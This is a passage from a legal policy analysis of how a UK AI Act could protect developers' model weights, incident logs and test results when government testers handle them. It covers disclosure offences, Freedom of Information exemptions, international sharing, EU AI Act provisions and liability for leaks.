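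An AI Act should not copy Part 9 without changes. If a developer ceased to exist, the ban on disclosing its weights would end, although the model might be as dangerous as before. The words "comes to a public authority" also describe documents supplied by a developer more clearly than results AISI produces by testing the model itself. A ban on disclosing information "obtained or created" under the Act would cover both.

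The offence could also make testers too cautious about sharing material. Officials could go to prison for sharing too much but usually face no penalty for sharing too little, so staff at the regulator might hesitate to send AISI a worrying log. The Act could reduce that risk with a gateway that expressly allows the regulator and AISI to exchange material about a model's safety, so that staff do not have to decide whether a general phrase covers it.

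### Freedom of information requests

Anyone, including a developer's rivals, can ask a public authority for information under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. In July 2026 the Prime Minister broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved AISI from there to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The Cabinet Office now has to answer requests for AISI's material. A new AI regulator would be subject to the Act only if Parliament or ministers brought it within the Act. Parliament left out the research agency ARIA in 2022.

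Three exemptions would matter most to developers. Section 43 covers trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests, but the authority must still release the information unless the public interest in withholding it is stronger. Section 41 covers information that the authority obtained from someone else, if that person or anyone else could sue for breach of confidence over its release. Section 44 applies if another Act bans disclosure. Sections 41 and 44 are absolute, so the authority does not apply the separate public interest test. However, a court would still consider the public interest when deciding a claim for breach of confidence.

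Section 41 covers only information "obtained from" someone else, which excludes more than a developer might expect. In a 2006 case, a journalist asked Derry City Council for its agreement with the airline Ryanair about the use of the city's airport. The Information Tribunal held that section 41 did not cover the agreement, because the council and the airline had made it together and neither had supplied it to the other. It then considered section 43 and ordered disclosure, finding that the public interest outweighed any commercial harm. A testing agreement between AISI and a developer could also fall outside section 41, as could the scores that AISI gets by running its own tests under request 1. The weights fall more clearly within it, because the developer would supply them.

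No leading decision covers a request for AISI's test results, so the outcome of one would be hard to predict. Timing would probably matter under section 43. Before a release, rivals could learn from the results what a new model can do and when it might appear. A year later, the same results might have little commercial value, but the public would still have a strong interest in knowing whether the developer had released a model it knew to be unsafe.

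A statutory ban on disclosure would remove most of this uncertainty, because section 44 would turn it into an absolute exemption. The ban would also prevent journalists and academics from getting results whose release would no longer harm anyone. If Parliament wants both secrecy and public scrutiny, the Act needs its own duty to publish, for example a summary of each evaluation within six months of a model's release.

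Developers also have no right to appeal if the Cabinet Office decides to release their information. The requester can complain to the Information Commissioner and then go to a tribunal, but the developer would have to learn of the decision in time and seek judicial review or an injunction. Official guidance encourages authorities to consult the developer first. An AI Act could make that consultation compulsory.

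### Sharing within government and abroad

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would create new gateways for sharing information about cyber incidents. DSIT's *Information sharing* (2025) explains that regulators under the bill could exchange information with other UK public authorities and government departments if it was relevant and proportionate to the purpose. A speaker in the Commons committee debate, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 18*, expected this to help detect crime, enforce the rules and spot new cyber risks.

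The gateway to departments would presumably let a regulator send the incident report in request 4 to the Cabinet Office, where AISI could read it. The purposes that DSIT lists include developing policy on cyber security and national security. Using the report to design a test of the developer's next model is harder to describe as developing policy, so the bill would need to mention testing if ministers want AISI to use such reports this way. AISI is also now in a different department from the bill, which the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport has taken over, according to Mondaq.

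The bill restricts onward disclosure more tightly than Part 9 does. A recipient that wanted to pass the information on for a purpose outside the regulations would need the consent of any business that could be identified from it. This would be valuable to a developer, which could refuse to let its incident report reach, for example, officials choosing a supplier for a government contract.

Sharing information abroad has been more controversial. MPs rejected an amendment on it by 246 votes to 162, according to a record of the bill's remaining Commons stages on MP Valerie Vaz's website. The amendment would have stopped authorities from sending information abroad to help prosecute crimes committed outside the UK if the Secretary of State had determined that the receiving country could not guarantee a fair trial. In October 2026 the government proposed its own limit, which Telecompaper reports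 would restrict international sharing to partners in the European Economic Area (the EU countries, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand).

A list of countries is easy to apply but a rough guide to whether a secret will be safe. The October proposal would exclude Japan, South Korea and Singapore, which belong to the same international network of AI testing bodies as Britain. If a test found that a model could attack a widely used type of power station control system, the government might want to warn all three. It could probably describe the danger without sharing anything the developer had supplied, though engineers might need more detail to fix the fault.

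The list also includes the places that some developers would worry about most. An American company might not want British officials to give its incident logs to US authorities investigating it, or to a European regulator that could fine it. Limiting how recipients may use the logs would help more than limiting which countries may receive them. For example, a rule could allow the recipient to use the logs to stop an attack but not to punish the developer.

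It is also unclear whether the October restriction would cover everything ministers obtained under the bill's AI clause. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) gives 7 December as the date for the Lords to consider the Commons' response. The bill would not govern material that developers give AISI voluntarily, which would remain subject to the terms of each agreement and the law of confidence.

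### How the EU protects developers

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose AI model if the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or to investigate risks that could spread widely across the EU. The Commission can request access through an API, which lets a program send prompts to the model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It must give its reasons and set a deadline. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

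Article 78 brings together several confidentiality duties that UK law scatters across statutes and court decisions. Authorities must protect trade secrets and source code, and may request only data that is "strictly necessary". They must also have effective cybersecurity and delete data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. The "strictly necessary" test is tougher than the limit on Ofcom, which can demand "any information that they require". A developer could use the test to resist a demand for its weights if the AI Office could learn enough through an API.

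The EU's approach to other countries differs from Britain's October proposal. Under Article 78, the Commission and member states can exchange confidential information with a foreign regulator if they have an agreement with it guaranteeing adequate confidentiality. Japan could therefore qualify by signing an agreement, and the United States would not qualify automatically. This approach seems better for AI because it depends on how the recipient will protect the material.

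Article 92 of the AI Act leaves the detailed arrangements for evaluations, including how the Commission selects outside experts, to procedural rules made by the Commission. It does not mention model weights or specify where tests must take place. The procedural rules therefore matter a great deal to developers, because "technical means" could cover anything from a website password to a copy of the model held in Brussels. The Act requires the experts to be independent of any AI provider. The AI Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requesting access, where the company can explain which systems hold its most sensitive material.

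Legal duties alone may not persuade developers to release their models in a country that can demand access to them. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the US, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The figures do not show how many of those delays were related to trade secrets, and companies also hold products back for reasons such as privacy law and translation. But they suggest that Parliament could not assume that every developer would accept a demand for its secrets to keep its British customers.

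### Handling a model and its test results

An AI Act could require AISI to test the most sensitive models only in a secure facility, either its own or the developer's. The main drawback is that other scientists could not repeat the tests. If AISI reported that an unreleased model had broken into a simulated bank, a university could not check the claim, and the developer might have replaced that version within weeks.

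To allow later checks, AISI could record its prompts, the settings, and a digital fingerprint of the weights (a short code that changes if anyone alters them). The Act could require the developer to keep that version of the model for two years. If the result mattered, for example because the regulator had used it to block a release, a separate team could repeat the test in the same facility. This repeat test would take longer than an ordinary replication, and the developer would not choose the team or the date.

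The regulator could also name the people who will see each item. English courts use a similar arrangement, called a confidentiality ring, when a company has to disclose secrets in a lawsuit against a competitor. Only named lawyers and experts can read the documents, and they promise the court not to use them for anything else. The list might contain four engineers for the weights and more people for the incident report in request 4, because a leak of the report would do much less damage.

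A short list makes it harder for testers to get help. A tester who notices something odd in a model's answers about viruses may need a virologist that afternoon, and a colleague who could spot a mistake in the test may never see it. The Act could let AISI add someone to the list within a day, after telling the developer. The developer should be able to object that the person works for a rival, but not that the person has criticised its models, because that could let the developer choose its own examiners.

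Outside contractors and secondees (staff on loan from another employer) create a conflict of interest. A testing company may earn most of its income from the developers it examines, and a secondee from one AI company would return there with whatever they had learned about another. A written promise of secrecy is hard to enforce once someone has changed jobs. In *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986), a sales manager left a company that sold fresh chickens from vans and used his knowledge of the company's customers, routes and prices to set up a competing business. The Court of Appeal held that the company could not stop him, because this information was not confidential enough to protect after he had left.

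A training method is much more likely to qualify as a trade secret than a delivery route, and a former tester would owe a duty to the developer that supplied it. But if the tester's new employer made a sudden advance, the developer would struggle to prove that the idea came from a document seen at AISI. Keeping rivals' secondees away from sensitive material, or making testers wait six months or a year before joining a competitor, would prevent the problem more reliably. These rules would also reduce the number of qualified testers. AISI recruited some of its early leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and people with that experience might not accept a job that barred them from their industry for a year afterwards.

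Deleting the weights is the simplest way to protect them, because nobody can steal a deleted copy. However, if a new way of drawing out dangerous abilities became known in March, testers could not try it on a model they had deleted in January. The developer could keep the old version under a preservation order, but testers would need to know that it was the same model, which they could check with the fingerprint.

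Results need different treatment from weights because AISI would need the results to track how models change over time, and other laws may prevent it from destroying them. Parties to a court case have to preserve relevant documents, and the police may need evidence from an incident. Once someone has made a freedom of information request, destroying the information to stop them from getting it is an offence. A sensible rule would be to delete weights and customer logs quickly, and keep results and test records for a fixed number of years.

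AISI could send the developer a draft before publication. The Competition and Markets Authority does this with its decisions so that companies can point out confidential figures. Five working days would usually be enough to find a trade secret or correct an error. However, the developer could also use the time to argue for gentler language, or to ask a court to stop publication while customers were already using the model. Under a voluntary agreement, AISI has a reason to give way, since an unhappy developer can refuse to share its next model. A statutory right of access would reduce that pressure.

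The Act could limit the developer's comments to trade secrets, factual mistakes and details that would help an attacker. AISI could then publish that a model had completed a 20-step attack on a company network without human help, while leaving out the prompts. Readers would have to trust a result they could not fully check. The developer would probably still object that publishing the result would hurt its sales, but trade secrets law does not protect a company from accurate but unfavourable findings.

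### If the weights leaked from government

If an official deliberately gave a developer's weights to an unauthorised person, the developer could sue for breach of confidence and seek compensation, as well as orders against any known recipient. *Ingenious Media* confirms that a public body can face such a claim like anyone else. The Tax Journal (2016) described the judgment as noteworthy because taxpayers had rarely won private claims against HMRC, but predicted that they would still be able to sue only in limited circumstances.

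A court order would be of little use once the weights were on the internet. In the *Spycatcher* case of 1988, the House of Lords refused to stop newspapers from reporting the memoirs of Peter Wright, a former MI5 officer, largely because the book was already on sale abroad. The developer could ask websites to remove the file, but people who had downloaded it could keep running the model without telling anyone.

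Hackers are a more likely cause of a leak, and the developer's claim would then be weaker. In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), hackers stole customers' details from the company behind Currys PC World, and a customer sued. The High Court rejected his claim for breach of confidence because the company had not disclosed or misused the details itself. It also rejected his negligence claim, partly because data protection law already required the company to keep his details secure. But data protection law covers information about people, so it would not help a developer whose weights were stolen.

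The developer would have a better argument in negligence than Warren had, because no data protection duty would overlap with the duty of care and the government would have created the risk by compelling the company to supply a copy. But English courts are slow to make public bodies pay for harm done by criminals, especially when the loss is purely financial. The developer could also bring a claim under the Human Rights Act for failure to protect its property. Judges award damages under that Act only if they are necessary to give just satisfaction, and the sums tend to be modest.

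These rules might not cover a leak by an insider. Andrew Skelton, an auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons, had a grudge against his employer and published the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that Morrisons was not liable for the leak, because Skelton was pursuing a personal vendetta and not doing his job. The government could use the same argument to deny liability for a tester who published a model's weights out of spite. Hartnett's case was different because he was speaking to journalists on what he regarded as HMRC's business.

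Criminal law would punish some of the people responsible but would not compensate the developer. Under the National Security Act 2023, a person who obtains or discloses a trade secret for a foreign power, knowing they are not authorised to do so, can go to prison for up to 14 years.

EU law gives companies a clearer route to compensation, because the treaties require the EU to make good damage caused by its institutions. In 1973 Stanley Adams, who worked for the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, told the European Commission about the firm's anti-competitive agreements. The Commission later gave Roche copies of documents that helped the company identify him, and the Swiss authorities arrested him. In *Adams v Commission* (1985), the Court of Justice held the Commission liable for half his losses, because it had broken its duty of confidence and failed to warn him of the danger. Adams had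 to bear the other half, partly because he had not told the Commission that the documents could identify him.

Parliament could close the gap in UK law by requiring the government to secure any weights it holds and to compensate the developer if it fails to do so. The developer would then not have to rely on the law of confidence to claim for a theft, and ministers would have a financial reason to spend enough on security. The size of the possible bill is a problem, since a frontier model can cost far more to develop than AISI spends in a year. The Treasury would probably insist on a cap on compensation, or on a rule that testers use the developer's own facility whenever they can.
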